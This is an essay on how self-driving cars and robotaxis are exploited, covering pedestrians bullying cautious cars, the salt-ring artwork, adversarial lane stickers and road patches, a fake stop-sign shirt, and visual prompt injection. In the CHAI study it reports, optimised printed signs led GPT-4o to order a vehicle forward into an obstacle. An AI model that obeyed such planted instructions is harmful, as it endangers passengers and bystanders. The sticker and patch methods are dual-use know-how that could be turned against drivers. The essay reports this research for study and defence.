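People can control a car that reliably stops for them. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Millard-Ball used the game to analyse how pedestrians and driverless cars would interact at crossings in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018). In an earlier summary, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), he pointed out that pedestrians usually give way to cars even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose in a collision and the driver may be drunk or looking at a phone.

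A simple sum shows how much work that small doubt does. Let g be what a pedestrian gains by going first, C the loss if the car hits them, and p the chance that the car won't yield. Waiting gains nothing. Stepping out gains g with probability 1 − p and loses C with probability p, so it pays when

$$(1-p)\,g > p\,C, \quad \text{which is the same as} \quad p < \frac{g}{g+C}$$

If g is 10 and C is 1,000,000, the threshold is about 1 in 100,000, so the pedestrian stays on the kerb even if there is only a tiny chance that the driver hasn't noticed them. If the pedestrian knows that the car always yields, p is zero, and stepping out is worthwhile however terrible a collision would be.

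Pedestrians act on the risk they believe they face, so it matters whether they can tell a driverless car from an ordinary one. Millard-Ball attached this condition to his own argument, according to The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell*. He expected the two to be hard to tell apart while driverless cars were being introduced, so people would keep waiting to be sure. Robotaxis with large sensors on the roof have mostly removed that doubt.

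No company could let its cars refuse to yield even once in 100,000 times, though the sum seems to suggest this as an easy fix. If people stepped out in front of each of Waymo's 4,488 cars ten times a day (an invented rate), the refusals would cause a collision about every two days. The threat would deter some people, but not a small child or somebody who hadn't seen the car. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and Markkula, 2018) also found a use for occasional refusals, with a more detailed model. If a car and a pedestrian can signal their intentions only by where they are, the best strategy for both includes some chance of letting a collision happen.

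This weakness has little to do with how well the car understands its surroundings. Even software that recognised every bluff would have to stop, because one mistake could kill someone. A human driver would stop too, but pedestrians can't be sure of that.

Millard-Ball expected driverless cars to be slow in dense cities as a result. In UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*, he compares this to driving along a street full of "unaccompanied five-year-old children". Cities could respond with fences along the pavement, fewer crosswalks and stricter enforcement against jaywalking, but he also saw an opportunity to give more streets over to pedestrians. People who prefer that outcome may not see the cars' caution as a fault.

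### How people treat cautious cars

A robot that yields to everyone may make no progress in a crowd, which engineers call the freezing robot problem. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) tested the game of chicken with a real vehicle. In Soni and Fox's model, a vehicle and a pedestrian approach the point where their paths cross, and on each turn both choose to move one square or two. If neither slows down, both incur a penalty, measured in seconds of lost time. The best strategy for each is to become more likely to slow down as they get closer, but never certain to.

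In the experiment, 27 people each crossed 20 times in front of a small self-driving vehicle. For safety, it moved at only 0.2 metres per second, and a researcher on board could cut the power at any moment. The participants had to take small steps from tile to tile, which slowed them down too. The pedestrian went first in 57% of the contested situations. That figure is weak evidence of who would win on a real street, because the researcher kept the contests even by starting the vehicle closer after each pedestrian win and further away after each loss.

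The penalty that best fitted the pedestrians' behaviour was 3 seconds, whereas Soni and Fox would expect people to value avoiding a real traffic collision at something like millions of seconds. If going first saves one second, the threshold in the sum above becomes 1/(1 + 3), so the vehicle would have to refuse to yield about one time in four to deter people. The participants had good reason to feel safe, given the speed and the researcher with the power switch. That researcher had to make an emergency stop three times. The participants concerned said afterwards that they had deliberately been testing the operator and would have been less aggressive if there had been no emergency stop. They behaved much as Millard-Ball argues people will when they know that the vehicle will stop.

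Drivers also exploit the car's caution, at least in a game. In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019), 55 people in the United States played online against a virtual self-driving car at a one-lane bridge. Whoever started closer had the right of way. Players earned 13 cents a round, less a cent for every two seconds they took. For 18 of them, the car always backed off when they drove onto the bridge out of turn. About 85% of all the players bullied the car at least once, and many of those whose car always backed off kept doing it. Players in that group generally knew they were being unfair, since only 32% called their own driving fair, while 91% said the car had driven fairly.

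People with nothing to gain also interfere with the cars. Moore and colleagues (2020), in *Defense Against the Dark Cars*, call this griefing, a term from online games for harassing other players. In road studies with a car that only appeared to be driverless, they filmed examples that ranged from playful to aggressive, but did not establish how common griefing is. Waymo, Uber and Volvo all reported that human drivers bullied their real driverless test cars, according to Wan and colleagues, and Waymo's cars struggled to pull away from stop signs because passing drivers took advantage of them.

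One robotaxi passenger in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) also complained that other drivers cut in because the car is too cautious to compete for a lane, which then forces it to brake hard. Another remembered seeing a robotaxi let others go first and stand still for more than 30 minutes. These are riders' impressions, and the second rider could not know what the software was doing during that time.

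### Blocking a car with someone inside

A person who can stop a car by standing in front of it can also trap its passenger. Motherboard's *Why Self-Driving Cars Could Be a Dream Come True for Car Thieves* drew this point from Millard-Ball's argument and speculated that gangs could herd a cautious car to a place where they could steal it or hurt the person inside. A milder version happened in San Francisco in 2024, when two men stood in front of a Waymo and demanded the phone number of the woman inside. She posted a video and said that the car had left her stuck in the street.

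Here the car's software probably read the scene well enough, since it didn't drive into the people in front of it. A taxi driver wouldn't have driven into them either, but could have reversed, sounded the horn or edged forward until they moved. A driver's presence might also have discouraged the men from trying. The passenger of a robotaxi can keep the doors locked and call the company or the police. It would help if the car treated people who stay in front of it and approach its windows as a reason to leave by any clear route. That requires some judgement about what they want, because people also stand in front of cars to help somebody who has fallen or to direct traffic.

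Most recorded attacks have been on the cars themselves, as with the eggs in Denver. Stern reports in *Top 12 Ways People Could Prank a Fully Driverless Vehicle* that police in Chandler, Arizona, recorded more than 20 incidents during Waymo's early testing there. People threw rocks at the cars, swerved towards them, punctured a tyre and, in one case, pointed a gun. None of these attacks depended on the car's caution, so they are better evidence of hostility than of people exploiting the software.

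### Cameras, fines and more assertive driving

Robotaxis carry cameras on every side, which changes the pedestrian's calculation. Suppose the car always yields, but the pedestrian has a chance q of being identified and having to pay a fine F. The pedestrian then benefits from stepping out only if g is greater than qF. If g is again 10 and the fine is 1,000 in the same units, a 1% chance of having to pay is enough to cancel the gain, and the threat is believable without anyone getting hurt.

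But people can only be fined for an offence, and a pedestrian who walks onto a crosswalk in front of a robotaxi has a right to be there, whatever their motive. Prosecutors declined to bring charges even over the Denver attacks. Cameras will probably work best against threats, damage and repeated harassment by the same person, and do little about thousands of people who each delay a car by a second or two.

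More assertive driving could win back those seconds. In the bridge game, Cooper and colleagues gave the other 37 players a car that retaliated. If a player bullied it, in the next round it sounded its horn, drove onto the bridge first and held the player up for 18 seconds. Most of the players who had bullied it stopped after a few rounds, and 73% of the group described their own driving as fair. On a real road, the same tactic would also delay everyone else in the queue. The players also met the same car 20 times in a row, whereas a robotaxi may never meet the same rude driver again. Retaliation might still work across a fleet, because the cars look alike and a driver who was held up by one would probably expect the same from the next.

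A gentler approach is to make pushing in unpleasant. The 3-second penalty in Soni and Fox's experiment may partly reflect discomfort at having a vehicle so close, as well as any fear of a collision. If so, a car that kept creeping forward at walking pace before it stopped might deter many people without hitting any of them. But in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), some participants said they kept a larger distance from automated cars that seemed aggressive, while others said they sped up to get in front of them. A car that creeps towards people also has less room to stop if one of them trips.

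It may not be necessary to go that far, because most people seem to leave the cars alone. Soni and Fox needed only three emergency stops in 540 crossings, with participants who knew they were safe. The Denver attacks were probably the work of one man. Robotaxis also get their passengers across San Francisco, which would be impossible if every pedestrian acted on that calculation. Many probably wait for a robotaxi out of habit or politeness, as they do for other cars. This evidence can't rule out a slower change, in which people learn to step out a little earlier when they see that the driver's seat is empty. Police records include thrown rocks, but nobody publishes a count of people who have learned to do this.

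## Painted lines meant to trap a car

A painted line can trap a car only if the car's software obeys it, because driving over the line does no harm. In 2017 the British artist James Bridle used this idea in *Autonomous Trap 001*, a ring of salt road markings that traffic rules would let a car enter but not leave. People still share pictures of it as proof that a few bags of salt can trap a self-driving car.

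### The salt ring on Mount Parnassus

Bridle poured the ring on March 14, 2017, on Mount Parnassus in central Greece. *Autonomous Trap 001* (Bridle, 2017), the artist's web page for the work, calls it a "performance". The ring was a solid white circle a few metres across, inside a dashed one. On ordinary roads this pair of lines often runs down the middle, and drivers may cross from the dashed side to overtake but not from the solid side. *Failing to Distinguish between a Tractor Trailer and the Bright White Sky* (Bridle, 2019) explains the ring in the same way. A car that obeys the rules of the road can therefore enter the ring but not leave it.

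In the video, a car enters the ring and then barely moves back and forth. It was an ordinary car with a human driver. In We Make Money Not Art's *Interview with James Bridle about human deskilling and machine understanding*, the interviewer asked what the machine was seeing, and Bridle replied, "The car in the video is not autonomous." Bridle had already said in Vice's *Meet the Artist Using Ritual Magic to Trap Self-Driving Cars* that the car in the picture was a research vehicle for a self-driving car still to be built. At least one reporter, Hunter-Hart, noticed at the time and wrote in *This Artist Explains How to “Trap” a Self-Driving Car With Witchcraft* that the car only seemed to be autonomous.

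Some of the confusion arises because Bridle really was working on self-driving software. An excerpt from Bridle's 2022 book, Macmillan's *Thinking Otherwise*, describes a rented SEAT hatchback with a few cheap webcams and a smartphone taped to the steering wheel. A neural network learned to match the camera view with Bridle's speed and steering. After a couple of weeks it could keep a vehicle on the road in a simulator, but the real car "never – quite – drove itself". The excerpt also introduces the ring as a test of this "automated companion", so readers could easily assume that the software was driving.

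Others have repeated the stronger version. Science Gallery London's *Autonomous Trap 001* says that Bridle built a self-driving car and that "The car is trapped." In July 2022, a Facebook post presenting the ring as a fun trick was shared nearly 100,000 times. The fact-checking site Truth or Fiction found that the ring was an artwork and found no sign that a self-driving car had been involved.

No robotaxi, or any other car in public use, is known to have been caught in such a ring, and nobody seems to have published a test of one. In a reply quoted by The Premier Daily, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, guessed that the ring would probably trap a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's basic driver-assistance system, but not one using its more capable Full Self-Driving software. Musk added that a ring of cones would stop a car using Full Self-Driving too. Even if the guess about Autopilot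 is right, the person in the driver's seat could steer out.

### When every exit breaks a rule

The ring still shows what a hard constraint can do. Suppose a car is standing inside it, and the planner may never take the car across a solid line from the solid side. Driving forwards, reversing or turning either way would cross the line within a metre or two, so the constraint rules out all of these paths. However large the penalty for delay, the car stays there for ever unless a person intervenes.

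Now suppose that crossing the line is a soft cost of 50 and that each second of waiting costs 1. If the planner keeps a running total of the time it has already waited, t, it leaves once

$$1 \times t > 50$$

which happens after 50 seconds.

The car needs the running total in order to leave. A planner that looks only 8 seconds ahead and starts afresh each time would compare a penalty of 8 for waiting with 50 for crossing. It would choose to wait every time, so the car would never leave, even though no rule forbade crossing. Someone watching from the pavement could not tell this car from one with a hard constraint.

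Even the 50-second wait is a little foolish. The car incurs a penalty of 50 for waiting and another 50 for crossing, when it could have crossed at once and incurred only the second. Behind a delivery van the same wait makes sense, because the driver may come back after ten seconds and save the car from having to cross at all. If nobody can say how long the obstruction will last, waiting until the penalty for delay equals the penalty for crossing is a sound policy, since the total is never more than twice the lowest possible. But salt stays where it is, so software that took this into account would have no reason to wait.

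Getting a car into the ring would also be harder than it looks in the pictures. The car has to cross both circles on its way in, and it would stop outside if its software treated every solid line as a barrier. The software must therefore interpret the circles as a pair that permits crossing in one direction, but then it could also detect, from a few metres away, that the car would not be allowed out on the far side. The car might still drive in and stop there if its planner rewarded every metre of progress, but a planner that calculated further ahead would route it around the ring.

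Drawing the ring around a car that has already stopped avoids this difficulty, and Bridle did talk to Vice about "quickly deploying" the markings. In that case, a solid circle would work just as well without the dashed one.

The car's software might not treat the solid line as a "do not cross" marking. The overtaking rule applies to lines that run along the road. A solid line across a lane is usually a stop line, where a driver stops, looks and then goes. A car facing outwards from the middle of the ring has a solid line across its path, so its software could plausibly treat that line as a stop line and drive the car out after a short pause.

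The trap is better suited to a planner with explicit rules than to Bridle's own software on Parnassus, which had no list of rules and had learned to imitate Bridle's driving from recordings. A ring of salt probably looked like nothing in those recordings, so the software's response would have been hard to predict. Bridle accepted part of this point, telling We Make Money Not Art that any machine trained to obey the rules of the road should obey the ring, but that it was "an open question" whether the training data for new cars included such rules.

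### How Waymo's cars treat a double yellow line

At least one robotaxi company sometimes lets its cars cross solid lines. Drivers on American roads are not supposed to cross a double yellow line, which separates opposing traffic, but they are not supposed to obstruct traffic either. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said in the Wall Street Journal article *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) that the company's cars now cross the line to get past a stopped delivery truck, as a person would.

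The same article describes a San Francisco passenger who once sat in a Waymo for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture from it. More recently, she found that the cars went round such obstacles, sometimes closer than she liked. Ludwick said the company had needed "confidently assertive" cars to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco.

This is an executive's description of the cars' behaviour, and it doesn't explain how the software produces it. The software may penalise crossing the line without forbidding it, Waymo may have written an exception for stopped vehicles, or a learned model may have picked up the habit from human drivers. If crossing is only penalised, the car would leave the ring once a growing penalty for waiting outweighed the penalty for crossing. An exception for stopped vehicles would not get the car out, because there is no stopped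 vehicle in the ring. A learned model might leave or stay.

A stuck Waymo could also contact a remote employee, who would recognise that the circle was salt, not paint, and could propose a path across it. But if the ban on crossing solid lines were absolute and also covered suggested paths, the car's software would reject the proposal, and somebody would have to go and drive the car out or sweep up the salt.

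Making road rules flexible is also risky because the car must then judge when to ignore one. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, watched a Waymo make a U-turn at a junction where a sign prohibited it. Bindley reports that Ludwick would not comment on specific incidents, so it is unclear whether the software missed the sign or detected it and gave it too little weight.

### Stickers and patches that moved the lane

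Researchers have used road markings to mislead real driving systems, but the best-known experiments are now old. They tested driver-assistance software from around 2018 to 2020, which required a person at the wheel to pay attention.

*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) summarises a test by Keen Security Lab, a security team at the Chinese technology company Tencent. The team put small stickers on the road surface, and a Tesla on Autopilot steered into the lane for oncoming traffic. According to the team's full report, as quoted by the security company Sophos, the car based its driving decision only on the lanes its cameras had recognised. Tesla answered that this was "not a real-world concern", because a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should always be ready to.

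Members of the team published a fuller version with university researchers in 2021. *Too Good to Be Safe*, by Jing, Tang and colleagues, tested a Tesla Model S with 2018 software. The researchers found where the car's computer kept the camera picture and the detected lanes in memory, then had a program try different markings on the picture to find ones that people would hardly notice but that produced a strong lane line in the output. When they put matching white stickers on a real road, the car detected a lane there too. At a crossroads, where the real lines stopped, it followed the false line and ended up 5.1 metres to the side, in the oncoming lane, at about 40 km/h.

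The researchers blame an overly sensitive detector. Sensitivity helps on roads with worn paint, so a less sensitive detector might have ignored the stickers but also missed some real lanes.

They also calculate that the swerve took 0.918 seconds, less than the 1.2 to 1.35 seconds they allow for a driver to react. That figure is hard to believe, because a car that starts out straight would need a sideways acceleration of at least 12 metres per second squared to move 5.1 metres sideways in that time, which is more than ordinary tyres can provide. At 3 metres per second squared, still a sharp swerve, it would take about 1.8 seconds. An alert driver might have had time to start correcting the steering, though a distracted one would not. Tesla confirmed to the researchers that the stickers could change the car's behaviour, stressed again that drivers must pay attention, and mentioned no plan for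 a fix.

*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software that keeps a car in the centre of its lane. The researchers left the real lane lines visible and designed patches that looked like dirty road repairs, with grey stains that made the software detect a bend in the lane. The software limits how fast the steering can turn, so at 45 mph one misread camera frame moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres. The stains therefore had to fool the software in frame after frame, while the car's movement changed the camera's view.

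In 80 scenarios based on recordings of real drives, the patches pushed the car out of its lane at least 97.5% of the time, and on average in 0.9 seconds or less. In a simulator, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck every time. A real car also hit dummy obstacles in all ten trials with its automatic emergency braking switched on. In these trials, the researchers fed the effects of a patch into the car's software instead of laying one on the road. The trials therefore show what would happen if the software were fooled, but are weaker evidence that a printed patch would fool it. The method also assumes that the attacker has full knowledge of the software.

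Each of these markings made a car drive somewhere it shouldn't, at speed, instead of trapping it. This is far more dangerous than a car sitting still inside a ring of salt.

### Maps and extra sensors

A robotaxi's other sensors and stored map may contradict a false line that its camera detects. Recent research suggests that this helps, but much of it deals with bad weather and faulty sensors rather than attackers, who can choose the most damaging error. *What Really Matters for Robust Multi-Sensor HD Map Construction?* (2025) found that a better way of combining sensors, along with changes in training, made road-mapping software more robust to 13 kinds of sensor fault. *Online Navigation Refinement* (2025) is closer to the sticker problem. Its software matches the lanes that a car detects to an ordinary navigation map, and it recovered the correct layout even when the lanes detected in simulated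 fog and rain included phantom ones.

But a car can also rely too much on its map. *NavMapFusion* (2025) describes another system that uses a stored map. It reports that the software sometimes left out parts of the road that its sensors could detect, because the map lacked them. When more than 70% of the map was missing, the system did worse than with no map at all. Randomly removing a tenth of the map during training made it more robust. No map includes a ring of salt on a mountain road, so software like this might drive straight over it. It might also drive over genuine lines that a road crew had painted the night before.

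Some manufacturers are moving from stored maps to maps that the car builds from its cameras as it drives. In *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving*, Lou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that two programs that build such maps tended to treat the two sides of a road as mirror images. Even without interference, one program mapped about a third of 100 asymmetric scenes, such as forks and merging lanes, as symmetric, and the other did so with 60. A flashlight or a printed patch at the roadside made the error more likely. In tests on recorded drives, up to 44% of the targeted routes became unreachable because the turn was missing from the car's map. The attacks also caused this kind of error in a real test vehicle at five places. Further training on forks and merges made the programs harder to fool.

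Newer end-to-end planners also have problems, but different ones. In *Off the Rails* (2026), printed patches raised the share of dangerously close approaches to other road users from 4.9% to 22.8% for one planner. No patch made any planner leave the road or, like the Tesla in 2019, drive the wrong way. The result comes from a single recorded drive, so it only weakly suggests that such planners hold their lane better.

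Tests of one part of a system can also overstate the danger. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work in which attacks hid objects from the detection software more than 70% of the time but failed to change what the complete driving system did. Tracking, planning and control can tolerate a brief error. None of these studies tested false lane lines on a complete robotaxi with its stored map and all its sensors, so it is plausible, but not demonstrated, that such cars would resist them.

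### Misreading a line and obeying it senselessly

The stickers and the salt ring involve different failures, though people often mention them together as ways of fooling a car with lines. The Tesla's software detected a lane that wasn't there, and following it was reasonable given that mistake. The ring works only if the software reads the lines correctly, including which side is dashed, and then follows them where doing so serves no purpose. Bridle saw this too, and told We Make Money Not Art that the ring, unlike most images designed to fool a machine, is also recognisable to people.

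If a road crew had painted the same ring by mistake, in official road paint, a driver inside it would still leave, perhaps after a moment of puzzlement. So although the salt ring could also be called a false marking, because salt isn't official paint, the driver's response to the line is what matters, whoever put it there.

The two failures also need different remedies. Jing and colleagues suggest that software should reject lines that are too small or bend too sharply, and should check lines against data from other sensors. This would help against stickers. It might free a car from the salt ring if the software happened to filter out the salt as dirt, but it wouldn't free a car from a ring of proper paint. Letting the car cross solid lines when it has good reason would free it from both rings. That wouldn't have helped the Tesla, which was keeping to the lane its software had detected. Signs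 and written words can also cause either kind of failure.

A car that stayed in the painted ring forever would be good evidence of shallow understanding. Solid lines keep vehicles apart where crossing would be dangerous, but an empty patch of ground has no other vehicles. A planner that treats the line as a hard constraint contains the rule without the reason for it. Staying for a minute would be much weaker evidence, because people also obey pointless signals for a while. Many drivers wait at a broken red light on an empty road at night, worried about a fine or something they have missed, before they decide to go.

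Leaving the ring wouldn't prove understanding either, since a growing penalty for delay is enough to make a car leave. Stronger evidence would be a car that left promptly when the ground around it was clear and waited when a bus was coming. A test on a real robotaxi would cost little more than the salt, and it should include a ring made only of dashes. If the car left the dashed ring but stayed in the solid one, it would almost certainly be obeying the traffic rule. If it stayed in both, the software might be treating the salt as an obstacle rather than obeying the rule.

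## Signs, gestures and written words that tell the car what to do

Drivers have to obey a stop sign on a post or a school crossing guard's paddle, but not the same design printed on a T-shirt. So a driver has to read a sign and also judge who put it there and whether it applies to traffic. Software can get this wrong by obeying people who have no right to direct traffic, or by ignoring people who do.

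### A stop sign on a shirt

Jason Carr, who makes online videos in Arizona, tested a fake stop sign on real robotaxis in 2024. According to CarExpert's *How a T-shirt stopped this autonomous car in its tracks*, Carr stood near the edge of a road in a shirt with a convincing picture of a stop sign. A Waymo stopped completely and drove on only when he walked away or hid the shirt. In his first video, according to CarScoops, he had come out from behind parked cars, so some viewers thought the car had stopped for a pedestrian. He tried again from the pavement, and the cars still stopped.

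The AI-written summary in *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024), an entry in the OECD's public list of AI incidents, concludes that the software mistook the shirt for a real traffic signal. That is plausible, but a car stops only briefly at an ordinary stop sign, and this one waited until the shirt was out of sight. Drivers wait like that for a crossing guard's paddle, but a cautious car would also wait for a person who might step into the road. If Carr hid the shirt by turning his back, he would also have looked less likely to cross. Several passes with Carr in the same place and posture, but wearing a plain red shirt, would have shown whether the picture made a difference.

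A stored map can help filter out false signs. If the map includes the permanent signs, the software can check any stop sign in an unmapped place to see whether it is on a post, whether it moves and whether there is a junction nearby. But many genuine signs are missing from maps. Road crews put up temporary stop signs when traffic lights fail, and crossing guards carry theirs. Software that ignored every unmapped sign would not stop for Carr, but it would also drive through a school crossing when a guard held up a stop sign.

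Context helps to identify a crossing guard, who usually wears a bright vest, stands in or beside a crossing and holds a stop sign out towards the traffic. But anybody can buy a vest and a sign, and most human drivers would stop for an impostor who had both.

How sure the car needs to be depends on what the sign or person is telling it to do. Let p be the probability that an instruction is genuine, R the cost of ignoring a genuine one and F the cost of obeying a false one. Obeying is the better choice when

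$$pR > (1-p)F, \quad \text{which is the same as} \quad p > \frac{F}{F+R}$$

Suppose that driving past a real stop sign, which risks a crash, is 1,000 times as bad as stopping for a false one, which wastes a few seconds. The car should then stop if there is more than about a 0.1% chance that the sign is real. If a stranger waves the car through a red light, wrongly obeying is the worse mistake, so the car should be about 99.9% sure that the signal is valid before it goes. Stopping briefly for Carr's shirt was therefore sensible even if the software thought the sign was probably false. But stopping so readily makes the car easy to delay, as with the cardboard boxes.

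### Officers directing traffic

A Waymo video from years ago, described by Digital Trends, shows a Chrysler Pacifica test car at a junction in Tempe, Arizona, where the traffic lights were out and police were directing traffic. The car recognised that the lights were out, stopped in the right place and later crossed safely. But a reader of the blog 4brad asked whether the officer's hand signal had mattered, because a car that just stopped and waited for the cross traffic to clear might have done the same. A better test would be for an officer to hold the car back from an empty junction.

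Waymo's second recall of November 2026, filed with the one over closed freeway lanes, concerned junctions where a person directs traffic. After stopping for an officer's hand signal, a car might not stay stopped and could enter the junction without permission, according to 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), a Chinese news report on the regulator's notice. The notice covered software from before a September 17 update.

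The recall followed a collision. According to Claims Journal, Waymo said the car had followed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The company finished updating the fleet on November 6, almost two weeks before it filed the recall. Press accounts mention only this collision and give no total number of incidents, so it is hard to judge how often the cars made the mistake.

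The software had apparently recognized the signal well enough to stop the car, but it may then have lost track of the officer. Suppose a 12-metre bus passes between the car and the officer at 4 metres per second, hiding the officer for about 3 seconds. If the perception software stops tracking a person after one second out of sight, the planner no longer takes the officer into account, and a green light or a gap in the traffic is enough for the car to go. Waymo has not confirmed this sequence, but it fits the company's account. A human driver would remember the officer and wait for the bus to pass.

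The car could avoid this by obeying the order until the officer gives another signal, but it would then be stuck if the officer went home while out of view. It could instead wait a while and then ask remote assistance whether anybody was still directing traffic. The fault therefore looks more like unhandled input than shallow understanding, since a better memory might fix it without giving the software a deeper understanding of the officer's role.

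This excuse is weaker for the cars that stopped for school buses and then drove on too early. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering nearly 3,000 cars into whether Waymo's 2025 fix had failed. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix. An extended stop arm and an officer's raised hand both mean that a driver must stop and wait until allowed to go, and the cars stopped more reliably than they waited.

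Police sometimes direct traffic by where they put their cars, without a gesture that a driverless car could look up in a list. One example is the Waymo that tried to overtake police on a California freeway, where they had stopped traffic to clear debris. Potter describes the incident in more detail in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*. The car edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitated, then went back into its lane when the officers closed the gap. Potter dates this to November 6, four days earlier than Rivers's account implies. Software that treated the patrol cars as slow vehicles with free space beside them would have had a reason to overtake.

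Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if an officer sends it down a diversion that leads onto a freeway, where Waymo no longer allows its cars. A planner with that ban as a hard constraint would have to refuse the officer. A taxi driver would probably obey and apologise to the company later. To resolve such conflicts, the software needs a way to rank the people and organisations that give it orders, which more accurate gesture recognition wouldn't provide.

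### Driving models that can read

Some researchers hope that vision-language models, which are trained on huge collections of text and pictures, will cope better. These models take in images and a written question, and answer in words. Such a model may have learned in training why an officer would block a road, and it can read a handwritten notice that no programmer anticipated. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) found in *CHAI* that people can exploit this ability to read by putting written instructions where the car's camera will see them.

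The attack works because the model converts the picture and the engineers' question about what the car should do next into the same internal form and processes them together. When a sign in the picture contains an answer, the model has no built-in way to distinguish a stranger's words from those of the car's makers. Security researchers call this prompt injection, or visual prompt injection when the words arrive through a camera. Software that only sorts objects into fixed types, such as "pedestrian" or "stop sign", can misidentify them, but it can't take a new instruction from words on a placard.

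For the driving test, the researchers used DriveLM, a system that shows a vision-language model pictures from six cameras around a car, asks it a series of questions about the scene and gets back an action such as braking. They ran it with OpenAI's GPT-4o and with InternVL2.5, a smaller model whose weights anyone can download. A second language model suggested short phrases for a sign and received feedback on which ones worked. An optimiser then searched for the best combination of phrase and colours. The researchers needed only the target model's answers, but they assumed that an attacker would know the question the engineers had given the model.

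The researchers also printed signs for a small robotic vehicle with a front camera. A second vehicle stood in its way, so the right command was to stop. The percentages below are how often the model chose the action the researchers wanted.

| Test | Model | No sign | With sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving photos not used to design the sign | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| Driving photos not used to design the sign | InternVL2.5 | 33.1% | 51.3% |
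| Real vehicle, sign on the obstacle | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% |
| Real vehicle, sign on the obstacle | InternVL2.5 | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Real vehicle, sign to one side | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 92.5% |
| Real vehicle, sign to one side | InternVL2.5 | 17.4% | 42.1% |

On the driving photos, the sign raised the rate by about 80 percentage points for GPT-4o but only 18 for InternVL2.5, which often chose the wrong action even without the sign. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was easier to steer because it reads text better. The models differ in many other ways, so comparing two is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that better reading alone makes a car safer.

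In its written explanation from one of the vehicle tests, GPT-4o identified the vehicle ahead and the danger of a collision if its own vehicle moved forward. It then treated the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe, and told the vehicle to go. The model had identified everything it needed to make the right choice, but it gave more weight to a sheet of paper on the obstacle than to the obstacle itself. A person who understood what signs are for would at least have wondered who had put it there. This is some of the clearest evidence of shallow understanding in any of these cases, though GPT-4o is a general-purpose model that nobody had trained to drive.

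The words usually mattered more than the look of the sign. In a simulated drone landing, GPT-4o chose the wrong roof 6% of the time when the researchers optimised only the colours, 26% when they optimised only the words and 73% when they did both. In the driving test, the figures were 58%, 66% and 84%, so optimising the colours as well as the words added less there. The 58% is high partly because the researchers picked the phrase for the colours-only signs at random from their list of promising ones. Signs in Chinese, in Spanish and in a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, which could help an attacker hide the message from passers-by who can't read it. But signs that haven't been optimised often fail. The researchers show two plain signs that didn't get the car to drive towards people on a crossing, and one of them worked after they changed its colours.

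These success rates can't be read as collision rates, because the driving test used still photographs and the figures for the small vehicle come from commands the models gave for photographs from its camera. One test in a flight simulator did involve movement. A drone always landed on the safer of two roofs until the researchers put a sign on the other one, and then it chose the dangerous roof in 92% of runs. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its results are a poor guide to how newer models would respond.

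Other researchers have since tried related attacks. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles that use foundation models, lists TRAP, which uses printed patches to interfere with the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Its developers tested it in simulation and physical trials. Another attack, PINA, gives false instructions to navigation software and has been tested only in simulation.

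### Training a car to know whom to obey

Better training may prevent attacks that use false signs. People learn to ignore a handwritten "free parking" sign taped over a parking meter, and a model could learn the same from enough examples. Chatbots provide some evidence for this. Their developers train them to put a user's request ahead of instructions hidden in a web page, which has made such attacks harder but hasn't ended them. The plain signs that failed also suggest that GPT-4o didn't obey every written instruction.

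A chatbot's software can label which text came from the user and which came from a web page. A car lacks such labels, because a genuine order from a construction worker and a false one from a prankster both arrive through the camera. The car has to distinguish them by the person's clothing and position, and by whether the order makes sense in that place.

Burbano and colleagues discuss several defences but tested none of them. Software could filter out any text in the picture, but the car would then be unable to read a sign held up by a construction worker, which is one of the reasons for using such a model. The car could accept instructions only from people it can identify. That might work for a smart speaker in a family home, but not on a public street full of strangers. They also suggest training the models to resist visual instructions, and using methods that can prove a small patch of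 the picture won't change the result. They argue that the machine ultimately has to decide whether an instruction suits its surroundings and its task.

Separate collision checks would provide some protection in the meantime. If a planner has its own laser-scanner data and treats avoiding collisions as a hard constraint, it can keep the car from driving into an obstacle whatever the language model recommends. This fits the earlier calculation, in which the car needs far stronger evidence to obey "go" than "stop". But the check wouldn't catch a false instruction to pull over or take the wrong turning, because the car could do either without coming close to hitting anything. The ability to read would therefore make a car less likely to be confused by unfamiliar but genuine notices, but would also expose it to false ones that a car unable to read would ignore.

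No written instruction of this kind is known to have changed the behaviour of a robotaxi carrying passengers. Carr's shirt is the nearest public example, but software can recognise a stop sign by its shape and colour without being able to read a sentence. A planted sign would work on a robotaxi as it did in the experiments only if the company let a vision-language model choose the car's actions and had no other software that could overrule it.

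## Cars that set one another off

Robotaxis also signal to other drivers. In the summer of 2024, Waymo's empty cars honked at one another through the night in a San Francisco parking lot, though nobody had put a cone, a box or a false sign in their way.

### The honking depot

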